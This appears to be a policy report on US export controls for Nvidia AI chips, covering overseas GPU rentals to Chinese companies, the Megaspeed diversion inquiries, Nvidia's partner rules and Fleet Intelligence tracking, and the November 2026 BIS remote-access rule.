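The main security argument for allowing rental is that a Chinese customer can be cut off from a machine in Osaka but not from one in Shanghai. Datasection's contracts, for example, let it withdraw if US rules change. But that right belongs to Datasection, not the US government, and an operator that earns nearly all its revenue from one customer has a strong reason not to withdraw unless the law forces it to. The chips may also be moved. The Decoder cites a report by The Information that the Chinese lab DeepSeek was training on thousands of Blackwells smuggled out of data centres in Southeast Asia.

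Supporters also argue that the money goes to American suppliers. Datasection agreed to pay $793 million for its first 15,000 GPUs, and much of that presumably reached Nvidia. Nvidia says winning the business of foreign clouds is "critical to maintain American technology leadership". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for exporting American hardware, models and software to allied countries, according to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*. If Chinese companies couldn't rent Nvidia GPUs, some would buy Huawei's chips instead, and their money would help Huawei improve them.

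How much revenue a ban would cost depends on whether operators could find other customers. Datasection thought this would be easy because demand was so high that losing its customer might stop operations for only a week or so. If that is right, Nvidia would have sold nearly as many chips without Tencent, and Chinese renters were mainly taking machines that somebody else wanted. Indosat's case supports Nvidia's side better, since Indosat would not order until INF Tech had signed. Replacement customers would also have been harder to find in 2025, when rental prices were falling, than in the shortage of 2026.

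The argument against allowing these rentals is that they undermine the purpose of the controls. BIS restricts AI chips mainly because of what China's military and intelligence services could do with the models trained on them. A model trained in Jakarta is identical to one trained with the same data and code in Shanghai, and its owner can copy the finished weights to China over the internet. Critics of the INF Tech deal also argued that the Chinese government can compel any company to cooperate with it, so even a sincere promise to do no military work may not last. Renting abroad does cause some inconvenience. Huang and Lin report that Chinese companies flew suitcases of hard drives to data centres overseas, but plane tickets cost little compared with renting thousands of GPUs.

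Defenders of rental can argue that a ban would push more companies towards smuggled chips, which nobody outside China can observe or turn off. That argument is weaker because the rentals have also been hard to observe. The Tencent deal became public through unnamed sources, and Datasection still won't confirm it. Allowing rental but requiring operators to report the ultimate user would have kept more of the benefit that defenders claim.

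It also matters whether the customer is training or running a model, a distinction BIS had accepted in the AI Diffusion Rule. If a European neocloud cut Moonshot off from 8,000 GPUs that were serving Kimi, the service would immediately lose capacity. If those GPUs had just finished training a model, Moonshot would still have the model. But an operator that rents out bare metal can't easily restrict a customer to inference, because the customer can start a training run on the same machines.

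## Megaspeed and the limits of checking a fast-growing buyer

By 2025 Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, was buying more Nvidia hardware than anyone else in Southeast Asia. It is accused of renting chips in data centres abroad to Chinese companies, and of sending chips to China. Reports often merge the two allegations. Renting chips abroad to Chinese companies was generally lawful until 19 November 2026, and seems to have been lawful in the case of INF Tech's servers in Jakarta. Sending chips to China, a form of what export officials call diversion, needed a US licence. Megaspeed denies illegal diversion, and by early December 2026 no prosecutor had announced charges against it.

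### Origin and ownership

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. A gaming company in Shenzhen is also called 7Road. International Business Times' *Megaspeed International* reports that Senator Tom Cotton described Megaspeed as a spin-off of the Shenzhen company, which he said the Chinese government owned. According to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), company filings name a single owner, Swiftdata, which was set up in October 2023 and, like Megaspeed, is registered in Singapore. The same two people are the only listed officers of both companies.

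The filings do not reliably show who ran the business. Alice Huang reportedly stepped down as managing director in late 2023, after eight months. But the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes her as chief executive, chairperson and a key controller of Megaspeed at the time of the investigation. The police questioned her in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left that August.

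Who controls Megaspeed matters because, with a Chinese parent, it would have needed a US licence for its purchases even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found a network of ultimate owners behind Megaspeed who "may have ties" to China. That doesn't show that Megaspeed has a Chinese parent, since an owner can have ties to China without being headquartered there.

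### The purchases and the money

Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue grew from zero to $294 million. Its cash-flow statement shows only $844,555 spent on investments in 2024, so most of the growth was probably funded by others, such as through customer deposits or supplier credit.

DIGITIMES reports that Bloomberg's analysis of customs data found Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. At the roughly $43,000 per GPU that Indosat paid, that would be more than 100,000 GPUs. Crypto News Navigator, summarising the same investigation, says Megaspeed completed most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule was due to apply from that day, so an honest buyer would also have had reason to hurry.

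The New York Times' *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* traced the chips to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. The newspaper found only two employees at Megaspeed's Singapore office on a weekday.

Some of the money came from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* carries a Reuters report, based on Singapore business filings, that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions had lent money to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Reuters later examined records of $13.3 billion in deals between Megaspeed, Apex and others, according to Business Today. One entry shows Apex paying a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems. Another shows a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips.

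Both entries come to about $3.45 million per system. Indosat's racks of 72 GPUs cost about $3.1 million each, so the systems were probably similar racks, and Apex's deposit seems to have covered the full price of the hardware. If the two entries don't overlap, they cover about 76,000 GPUs, more than twice the cluster ByteDance planned in Malaysia. Both were amendments to an agreement to supply computing power, so Apex was formally a renter. But a renter that pays for the machines in advance looks a lot like a buyer, and Apex would have needed a licence to buy them because it is a subsidiary of a Chinese company.

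### Evidence that Chinese companies rented the chips

The payments from Apex are the best public evidence of rental, since a company that pays $2 billion for computing power presumably means to use it or resell it. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the data centres appeared to serve customers in China remotely, and noted that this could be unlawful if Megaspeed was acting on behalf of a Chinese company. According to CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months*, the Times reported in November 2026 that the chips had stayed in Malaysian data centres and that customers in China had rented them.

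The records Reuters examined show payments, but they do not identify the end users or establish that anybody in China logged in. Apex could have been buying capacity for Alibaba's cloud customers in Southeast Asia. Usage logs would settle this, and Megaspeed or the data centre operators should have them. Alibaba has said that Apex never diverted restricted chips, which does not rule out that Apex rented them.

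### Evidence that chips went to China

The case that Megaspeed diverted chips rests largely on hardware that outsiders cannot find. BitcoinEthereumNews' *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* reports that Bloomberg compared the company's imports with the hardware apparently running in its known data centres, and the imports were far larger. This gap is a good reason to investigate, but it has possible innocent explanations. Megaspeed bought in a rush when buildings with enough power were scarce, so some chips may have been in storage, and reporters may not have known about every site.

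Indonesian police searched the premises of a Megaspeed subsidiary earlier in 2026, at the FBI's request. They found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, but no GPUs, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). An unnamed Indonesian official told the newspaper that investigators believed much of Megaspeed's hardware had gone from Indonesia to China, possibly by private jet. A complete 72-GPU rack weighs more than a tonne, so moving thousands of racks by private jet would be very hard, though smugglers could remove the boards that hold the GPUs. The search suggests that nobody had installed chips at that site, but it does not suggest that the chips were in China.

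A source told CBS News that Singaporean investigators suspect "some or all" of the servers Megaspeed ordered went on from Malaysia to China. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was "no indication" that they had been re-exported. Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia* reports that his trade ministry said it had never given Speedmatrix a permit to re-export chips and was checking with customs whether any had left anyway. Malaysia has required these permits only since July 2025, about two months after Megaspeed's buying rush, so chips that left in May or June would not have needed one.

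Business Today also carried the headline of a report that restricted Nvidia chips had surfaced at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed. If investigators can match those chips to Megaspeed's orders, that would be much stronger evidence than an empty rack. However, the records Reuters examined do not show any hardware being shipped to China.

C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted GPUs that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, equal to 0.3% of the value of Megaspeed's known imports. US prosecutors allege diversion on a far larger scale in their case against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others. That case involves $2.5 billion of servers sold to a Southeast Asian company, and no court has convicted the three defendants. This evidence makes large-scale smuggling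 through the region plausible, but it doesn't show that Megaspeed took part.

Megaspeed could have rented out some chips and diverted others, or rented out a chip for a time and then moved it. But a GPU can't run in Malaysia for a customer while it is in Shanghai. The more of its hardware Megaspeed needed to supply the capacity Apex had paid for, the less it had left to divert.

### The inquiries

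The US investigation began first. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. Commerce had therefore been investigating for months before Megaspeed completed most of its purchases, and Nvidia's ban came only after those purchases.

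The ban may also have been incomplete. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said Megaspeed kept buying chips after the listing and asked whether the ban covered subsidiaries such as Speedmatrix. The joint statement addresses neither point. Nvidia's chips usually reach a cloud through a server maker, so a "no sell" list works only if server makers follow it and recognise the buyer's other names.

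Singapore's police and customs had been investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, since February 2025. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, so the investigation concerned suspected false declarations about the purchase of servers. The police and customs learned of the American interest only on 24 June 2025, when BIS officers carried out a voluntary check at Megaspeed with Alice Huang present. The police interviewed her the same day and kept her passport for eight months. In February 2026 they concluded that there was too little evidence that she had committed an offence over the declarations, but they warned her for playing down her role in Megaspeed and barred her from returning to Singapore. The investigation of the company continues.

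In November 2026 the New York Times reported that US authorities had concluded she was a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies this, and Reuters could not verify it. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* cites a CNN report that US officials disagreed about the evidence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November while the company's board investigated reports that foreign intelligence had targeted him, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. These events put pressure on the Commerce Department, though they don't establish where the chips are. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that Commerce had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, and asked whether Nvidia had known its client.

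BIS added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, Apex and three other companies to its Entity List on 23 November. BIS will, by default, refuse any licence to supply them, even with spare parts. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that diversion had occurred.

The delay has led to suspicions that Nvidia influenced the investigation. An unnamed Commerce official told the New York Times that Nvidia's general counsel had contacted investigators in August 2025 and said that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had permitted it. The staff declined a meeting, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Commerce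 later paused its work, reportedly at the Justice Department's request. The delay may not have been specific to Megaspeed. Commerce had added no company to the list since October 2025, according to the Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

### What a check could have caught, and when

Nvidia or a server maker could have examined the ownership records before the first large order. From March 2023, the Singapore register would have shown that Megaspeed had just dropped a name it shared with a Shenzhen company. The 2023 accounts, which should have been available well before the rush of spring 2025, showed no revenue. A supplier that received a very large order from such a company had good reason to ask who was paying, and the answer might have led to Apex. But the supplier could not have traced Alice Huang through the listed officers, or learned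 from any company register where the chips would go.

Before delivery, a supplier could also have compared the order with the buyer's electricity supply. More than 100,000 GPUs would need roughly 200 megawatts if they used as much power as GB300s, and data-centre owners would know how much power Megaspeed had contracted for. BIS advised suppliers to check that a new buyer's site could power the chips, but it issued that guidance on 13 May 2025, two days before the rush ended.

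Nvidia said there was no evidence of its chips being smuggled into China, according to The New York Times. Site visits could test that claim only after the chips had arrived. A visitor can confirm that a hall holds working GPUs, but to learn whether any are missing, the visitor needs the serial number of every GPU sold to Megaspeed and its subsidiaries, and has to find each one, including any in storage. If sites are visited on different days, machines can be moved between them in the meantime. Even a complete count can't show whether GPUs are moved afterward.

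The best time for a full count was probably June 2025, a few weeks after most of the purchases. BIS did its check that month, but apparently in Singapore, while the servers in the police investigation had gone straight through to Malaysia. The officers could question the chief executive and read documents in Singapore, but they couldn't count the servers.

Counting the chips would not have shown who was renting them, because a GPU looks the same whoever logs in to it. Investigators would have needed contracts and records of payments and logins, which they could have asked for as soon as the first customer paid a deposit.

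By the time Indonesian police found the empty racks in 2026, an inspection could no longer show whether the chips had been removed or had never arrived, so investigators needed shipping records. Singapore asked the United States in July 2025 to help it obtain information from Supermicro, and says it has received little. According to RedState's *Singapore's Nvidia Revelations Raise New Questions About Commerce's Paused Chip Probe* (2026), Supermicro says that it cooperated and that Megaspeed was never its customer. Both accounts of the sales could be right if other companies bought the servers and passed them on. Supermicro's records may then stop at the first buyer.

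## Nvidia's partner programmes and DGX Cloud Lepton

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list only after Megaspeed had made most of its purchases. A chip supplier can also influence small clouds in ways other than refusing to sell to them. Nvidia decides which of them get its endorsement and preferred access to chips, rents capacity from some, and has offered their GPUs to developers through its DGX Cloud Lepton marketplace. In 2026 it also began to set rules about whom these clouds could serve.

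### The Nvidia Cloud Partner programme

A neocloud that buys from Nvidia can apply to become an Nvidia Cloud Partner. On a Chinese-language application form, Nvidia defines a cloud partner as a company whose main business is offering hosted software and services to end customers. Applicants give their headquarters location, their annual revenue, the size of their sales and technical teams, and the revenue they expect from Nvidia products in the first year. These are questions a sales department would ask any new partner, and Nvidia would learn little from the answers about who will rent the GPUs.

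Some partners also have the title Reference Platform Cloud Partner, which means they build on Nvidia's reference architecture for clouds, as NVIDIA explains on its partner page. A reference architecture is a tested plan for connecting servers, networks and storage, so a new company that follows it doesn't have to work out how to link thousands of GPUs. Only six providers worldwide had the title when it began in May 2025, according to GMI Cloud (2025), which was one of them. Nvidia doesn't appear to publish the total number of its cloud partners.

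*Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. In a shortage, the access is probably worth more than the endorsement, because a cloud that gets GPUs six months before a rival can sign customers first. Nvidia also sends partners some business. Startups in two of its support programmes, Inception and Connect, can ask cloud partners for free credits, according to another Nvidia page.

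Nvidia may also become a partner's customer. *NVIDIA Requirements for AI Clouds*, which NVIDIA (2026) revised for the third time in September, is mainly meant to tell partners what they must provide to rent capacity to Nvidia. In February NVIDIA had described the first version as standards for cloud partners in general. A partner must start work on an outage within 15 minutes at any hour and keep storage available 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month. Each block of GPUs it hands over, for example 512, must perform within 5% of Nvidia's target. Nvidia tests what it can with its own software and relies on self-grading and a review for the rest. At the price Indosat paid per GPU, a block of 512 would cost about $22 million, so the smallest providers couldn't qualify.

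These service levels cover how well the machines run, not who rents them. One definition could still help an investigator. A system counts as "auditable" if the provider keeps searchable records of who did what, to which resource and when. But these records identify an account, and the provider may not have verified the company behind it.

Nvidia has even guaranteed demand for a few partners. In September 2025 it agreed that, until April 2032, it would buy capacity CoreWeave could not sell to other customers, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. A small cloud may therefore depend on Nvidia for its chips, its reputation and some of its income.

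### DGX Cloud and Lepton

Nvidia launched DGX Cloud in 2023 to sell computing power directly to businesses such as banks and drug companies. It spent around $13 billion renting back its own chips from AWS and other large clouds, then resold some of that capacity to customers including Amgen and ServiceNow, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia rumored to focus DGX Cloud on own research*. Nvidia was now competing with the companies that bought most of its chips. It charged more than they did, and insiders told The Information that demand stayed low.

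By the second half of 2025, Nvidia was using most of DGX Cloud for its own research. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia steps back from DGX Cloud* reports that Nvidia stopped attributing its multibillion-dollar cloud commitments to the service in its results for the quarter ending in July. TechRadar's *Nvidia is reportedly reshuffling its cloud efforts to better combat growing competition* reports that the DGX Cloud division became part of the main engineering and operations business. Nvidia denied any change of strategy. Alexis Black Bjorlin, the executive in charge, said DGX Cloud was fully booked and would keep growing, which could be true even if Nvidia had made most of the bookings.

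DGX Cloud Lepton, which Nvidia announced in May 2025, was a way to reach the same developers without competing so directly for them. Nvidia would run a marketplace for machines supplied by its partners. ETCentric's *DGX Cloud Lepton* lists ten founding clouds: CoreWeave, Crusoe, Firmus, Foxconn, GMI Cloud, Lambda, Nebius, Nscale, SoftBank and Yotta. Nvidia claimed that together they had tens of thousands of GPUs for on-demand or long-term rental. In June it said that AWS and Azure would also take part.

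A developer's company obtains GPUs from a participating cloud, choosing a region if its data has to stay in one country. The GPUs then appear in the company's Lepton account as a "node group", and an administrator decides who can use the group and how much. The developer packages the program as a container. According to NVIDIA, the container can run as an interactive session for writing and testing code, a batch job such as a training run, or an endpoint that answers requests from a finished model. For a batch job, the developer chooses a node group and states how many GPUs and how much memory the job needs. NVIDIA says Lepton then starts the containers on the partner's machines and shows GPU use, memory use and temperature while they run.

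According to Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia announces DGX Cloud Lepton*, developers can acquire the GPUs directly through the participating clouds or connect machines they already have. This suggests that the cloud signs the rental contract and bills the customer, while Nvidia provides the software. On DGX Cloud, by contrast, the customer paid Nvidia, which paid the cloud.

Usually, one company knows the customer while another can observe the machines, and this arrangement could help with that problem. The partner knows who pays, and Lepton's software has information about which containers ran, on how many GPUs, and how hard the GPUs worked. An investigator would need records from only the partner and Nvidia, and the partner relies on Nvidia for chips. A chain of resellers may involve several companies with no such tie between them.

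The reported conflict with cloud providers was mostly about DGX Cloud, but Lepton also gave small clouds a reason for caution. A developer who learns Nvidia's interface instead of the cloud's own can easily move to another partner at the next renewal. A cloud with idle GPUs might accept that risk in return for customers, but in the shortage of early 2026, few partners would have needed help finding customers.

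Nvidia has not announced that it is closing Lepton. Its main DGX Cloud page offered sign-up in January 2026, and that month Nvidia removed a passage about early access from its introductory post. Nvidia still had a product page for Lepton in July. However, the newest posts in its *DGX Cloud* series, up to November, are about cluster performance, data-centre software and recovering from failed training runs. Nvidia seems to have turned its attention to helping partners run their clouds well. Outsiders have no figures for how many developers rented through Lepton.

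### The whitelist and the 51% cap

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had drawn up a "white list" of Asian companies authorised to buy its AI chips. Nair writes in *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports* that more than half of the previous customers, particularly neoclouds, failed the first review, though they could change their practices and apply again. Nvidia focused its checks on Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, where its staff visited data centres, verified contracts and interviewed end users. The Commerce Department reportedly provided oversight and political backing. The report relied on three unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it.

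Interviewing end users goes well beyond asking where a shipment is headed, and might have identified INF Tech as Indosat's customer, or Tencent behind NauNau Japan. But passing these checks is expensive. In Business Today's *New rules of AI chip access*, the analyst Pareekh Jain expects Indian clouds to need compliance, legal and operational staff to pass Nvidia's vetting. Devroop Dhar of the consultancy Primus Partners thinks the delays will hurt startups most, because they have little money and tight schedules. So a small cloud that failed the review may have been hiding a customer or may only have had poor paperwork, and the published accounts don't show which.

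The whitelist left fewer companies able to buy chips, so more Chinese groups turned to renting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. In early November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had also told clouds worldwide to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* says the Financial Times had five sources and that existing contracts were exempt. Nvidia's sales and regional teams gave the instruction orally, with no written notice, according to The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports*.

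The cap's meaning is unclear without a written text. Most reports describe it as a share of services, but TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* calls it a share of revenue. If a cloud rented 4,000 H100s to European customers at $2.50 an hour each and 2,000 B300s to a Chinese company at $6, the Chinese company would have a third of the GPUs but provide about 55% of the revenue. The cloud would meet the cap if services were measured by number of GPUs, but break it if the cap applied to revenue.

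It is also unclear which customers count as Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* notes that operators now have to track the Chinese share of their business. Datasection, for example, could count its contract with NauNau as Japanese unless it was willing to tell Nvidia who the end user was.

Since the cap limits a proportion, it affects small specialised clouds much more than large ones. Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 GPUs from Oracle in South-East Asia, and Oracle has enough other business that it could probably sign another such deal without reaching 49%. A new cloud with 2,000 GPUs and one Chinese customer would break the rule. The cap would make Chinese companies spread their rentals over more providers, but it would not necessarily reduce the total they rent. One Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that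 it was "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US", so some small clouds might shrink.

Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the cap. In its statement on the report, it said US policy encourages clouds "to win business everywhere they can", which fits poorly with a limit on their business in China. Nvidia may have wanted to put nothing in writing, because a published limit on Chinese customers would invite objections from Beijing and be harder to relax than a verbal one.

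### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Fleet Intelligence is monitoring software for data-centre GPUs. Nvidia first showed it in December 2025 as an optional tool and made it generally available in May 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends data from the GPUs to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, where the operator can see the whole fleet on one screen. The data include power, temperature, how busy each GPU is, how fast data moves through its memory and between chips, and hardware errors. The agent also checks whether drivers and firmware (the software built into a device) match across the fleet. The agent's code is public, so an operator can inspect what it collects.

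Nvidia's monitoring software is read-only. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia cannot use it to switch off a GPU or change how one behaves. If a chip turns up in Shanghai, Nvidia can tell the authorities or refuse to repair it, but the chip will go on working.

The service uses attestation to prove that a GPU is genuine. Attestation generally relies on a secret key inside the chip. The service sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it with a description of its firmware, all signed with the key. The service then verifies the signature. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old answer. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence supports attestation for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, but not for Hopper,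 which includes the H100. For an H100, Nvidia has to trust what software on the operator's own server reports.

Attestation would make it much harder to pass off dummy servers as real ones, because an empty shell can pass a quick visit but can't produce the required cryptographic signature. Prosecutors allege that the Supermicro co-founder and two others showed inspectors dummy servers after sending the real ones on.

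Nvidia estimates a chip's location by timing messages between the chip and Nvidia's servers, a method Reuters described in December 2025. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) says this can indicate the country in which a chip is running. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Singapore receives a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds.

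A fast reply therefore rules out distant places, provided that the chip itself signed it. Otherwise a computer in Malaysia could reply on behalf of a GPU in Shanghai. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because a busy network or a deliberate delay can make a nearby chip look distant. Timing can also hardly distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait, because the difference is a fraction of a millisecond.

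| Question | What Fleet Intelligence can supply | What an investigator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chip genuine? | Signed proof for Blackwell and Vera Rubin; unsigned data for H100s | For H100s, a visit to read serial numbers |
| Where is it? | An estimate, probably of the country | A visit to confirm the building |
| How hard is it working? | Readings of use, power and temperature | Assurance that nobody has altered the readings |
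| Who is renting it? | Nothing | Contracts, payments and login records |
| What is the work for? | Only the pattern of use | The customer's programs, or an honest account of them |
| Where is a chip that has stopped reporting? | Its last reading | Shipping records or a physical count |

For overseas rental, the most serious gap is that location checks don't identify the customer. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* gives the example of an operator that rents a server to an authorised customer and later gives a different customer access. A location check can't detect that change, and every GPU that INF Tech rented in Jakarta would have passed one.

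Keeping the agent running would also be harder on bare metal, because the renter controls the operating system. The operator could require every renter to install the agent and leave it on, but a renter could still remove or change it. Nvidia would then see only that the GPU had stopped reporting, as it would if the GPU were broken, in storage or being shipped. Operators may also resist the requirement for fear of losing bare-metal customers.

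Until late 2026, operators could decline to use Fleet Intelligence. On 6 November, Bloomberg reported that South-East Asian clouds had to enrol to become Nvidia Cloud Partners. It wasn't clear whether existing partners also had to enrol, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all neoclouds outside the United States. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the purpose is to let neoclouds verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also said it would keep checking sites after delivery, apply the US remote-access rule worldwide, and appoint a chief compliance officer who reports to both Jensen Huang and the board.

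Nvidia has therefore confirmed the tracking requirement, in a broader form than Bloomberg reported. It has also confirmed the "no sell" list, which Huang discussed under oath in the Senate on 3 December. It does not appear to have confirmed the whitelist or the 51% cap.

Nvidia's announcement set no date for clouds to comply, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company disclosed no penalty for those that don't. Nvidia did not say how many GPUs non-US neoclouds own, only that the software covers more than 100,000. For comparison, Megaspeed alone may have imported that many, and Nvidia's own DGX Cloud fleet has hundreds of thousands.

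### A chip supplier as enforcer

The main argument for letting Nvidia enforce rules is its speed and reach. Nearly every small cloud needs its next order of GPUs, so Nvidia can set a condition in Osaka, Johor and Oslo at once without consulting anyone. It seems to have introduced the 51% cap over a single summer, whereas BIS took until November 2026 just to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. Nvidia also knows what its customers are building, because it helps design their clusters, and it can refuse an order on a suspicion that would not support a prosecution.

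Nvidia keeps some of this power after the sale. Huang told shareholders in June 2026 that smugglers can't get Nvidia's support or repairs, and that data centres built with diverted chips will fail, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026). He was probably exaggerating, given the prices Chinese buyers pay. A B300 system that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in October. A buyer who pays that much can afford to lose some machines to faults, and a small operator might earn more from reselling its servers than from keeping its partner status.

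Speed also helps only if the supplier chooses to act. Huang testified that he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. That was months before Megaspeed's buying rush. Huang maintains that Nvidia's own investigations had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Even so, Nvidia kept supplying Megaspeed while knowing it was under investigation, although it was free to refuse a buyer for any reason.

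Legislators from both parties blamed weak controls or greed. After hearing from Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, said the company's controls had probably been those of a video-game chip company (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang at the Senate Banking Committee hearing of deliberately putting profit first (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). These are accusations by politicians in a scandal, but Nvidia did have a financial motive. It booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72% more than the year before (CNA, *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*). That figure includes some sales to Taiwan and China.

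Nvidia has less motive to keep supplying a doubtful neocloud during a shortage, because it can sell the same chips to another buyer for the same price. The whitelist and the cap both date from 2026, when rental prices were climbing and Washington was pressing for action. Megaspeed's buying rush came in 2025, when rental prices were falling. This doesn't show whether Nvidia would keep its rules if it had unsold stock, but a regulator should not assume that it would.

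The law obliges Nvidia to do some of this work. In a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren reminded the company that it can break the export rules by aiding someone else's violation, and that several of its duties depend on what it knows about the end user. However, no law requires Nvidia to limit a cloud's Chinese customers to 49%, publish its criteria or treat similar clouds alike. A company can at least read a BIS rule and work out whether it complies. A neocloud that Nvidia has dropped can reapply to Nvidia, but no independent body will hear its case.

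Nvidia might treat clouds unevenly because it has stakes in some of the companies it judges. For example, it has invested in Nscale, which depends on ByteDance for most of its revenue. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has favoured Nscale, and the exemption for existing contracts covers every cloud. But if Nscale and a Malaysian cloud without Nvidia investment both signed new Chinese customers, outsiders could not check whether Nvidia had held them to the same rule.

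The Commerce Department might be able to check, if its reported oversight of the whitelist gives it access to the reviews. Huang told the Senate that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and promised to share information with the government, according to Business Today's *'Chips smuggled into China'*. Nvidia's interviews and site visits would be more useful if BIS received the results, including the names of the clouds that failed. Until then, a cloud that loses its place on the list can try another server maker or buy second-hand, and the seller may not know that Nvidia has turned it down.

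## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

The US government set a legal limit on renting to Chinese companies two weeks after the first reports that Nvidia had told clouds to keep Chinese customers below half of their business. BIS announced the remote-access rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS has to enforce the rule but is not part of either body. The law firm WilmerHale takes the announcement's wording as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

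### How section 744.24 works

The core of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. Suppose a Japanese cloud orders 1,000 B200s from a server maker and plans to rent 400 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company. The server maker needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to "covered companies". These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. The 400 B200s rented to the subsidiary come to 14.4 million TPP, so the server maker needs a licence if it knows about the plan. If the cloud planned to rent only 300 to covered companies, the total would be 10.8 million TPP and section 744.24 would not require a licence.

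The data centre can be in any foreign country, and no licence exception is available. BIS will decide applications case by case. That is more lenient than its policy on selling the same chips to the Singapore subsidiary, which is a presumption of denial under its January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026). But BIS has not said what factors it will consider for rentals.

Lawyers worked out how much hardware it takes to cross the threshold in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

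| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Smallest number above 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 GPUs) | 2.6 million | 5 racks |
| GB300 rack (72 GPUs) | 3.9 million | 4 racks |

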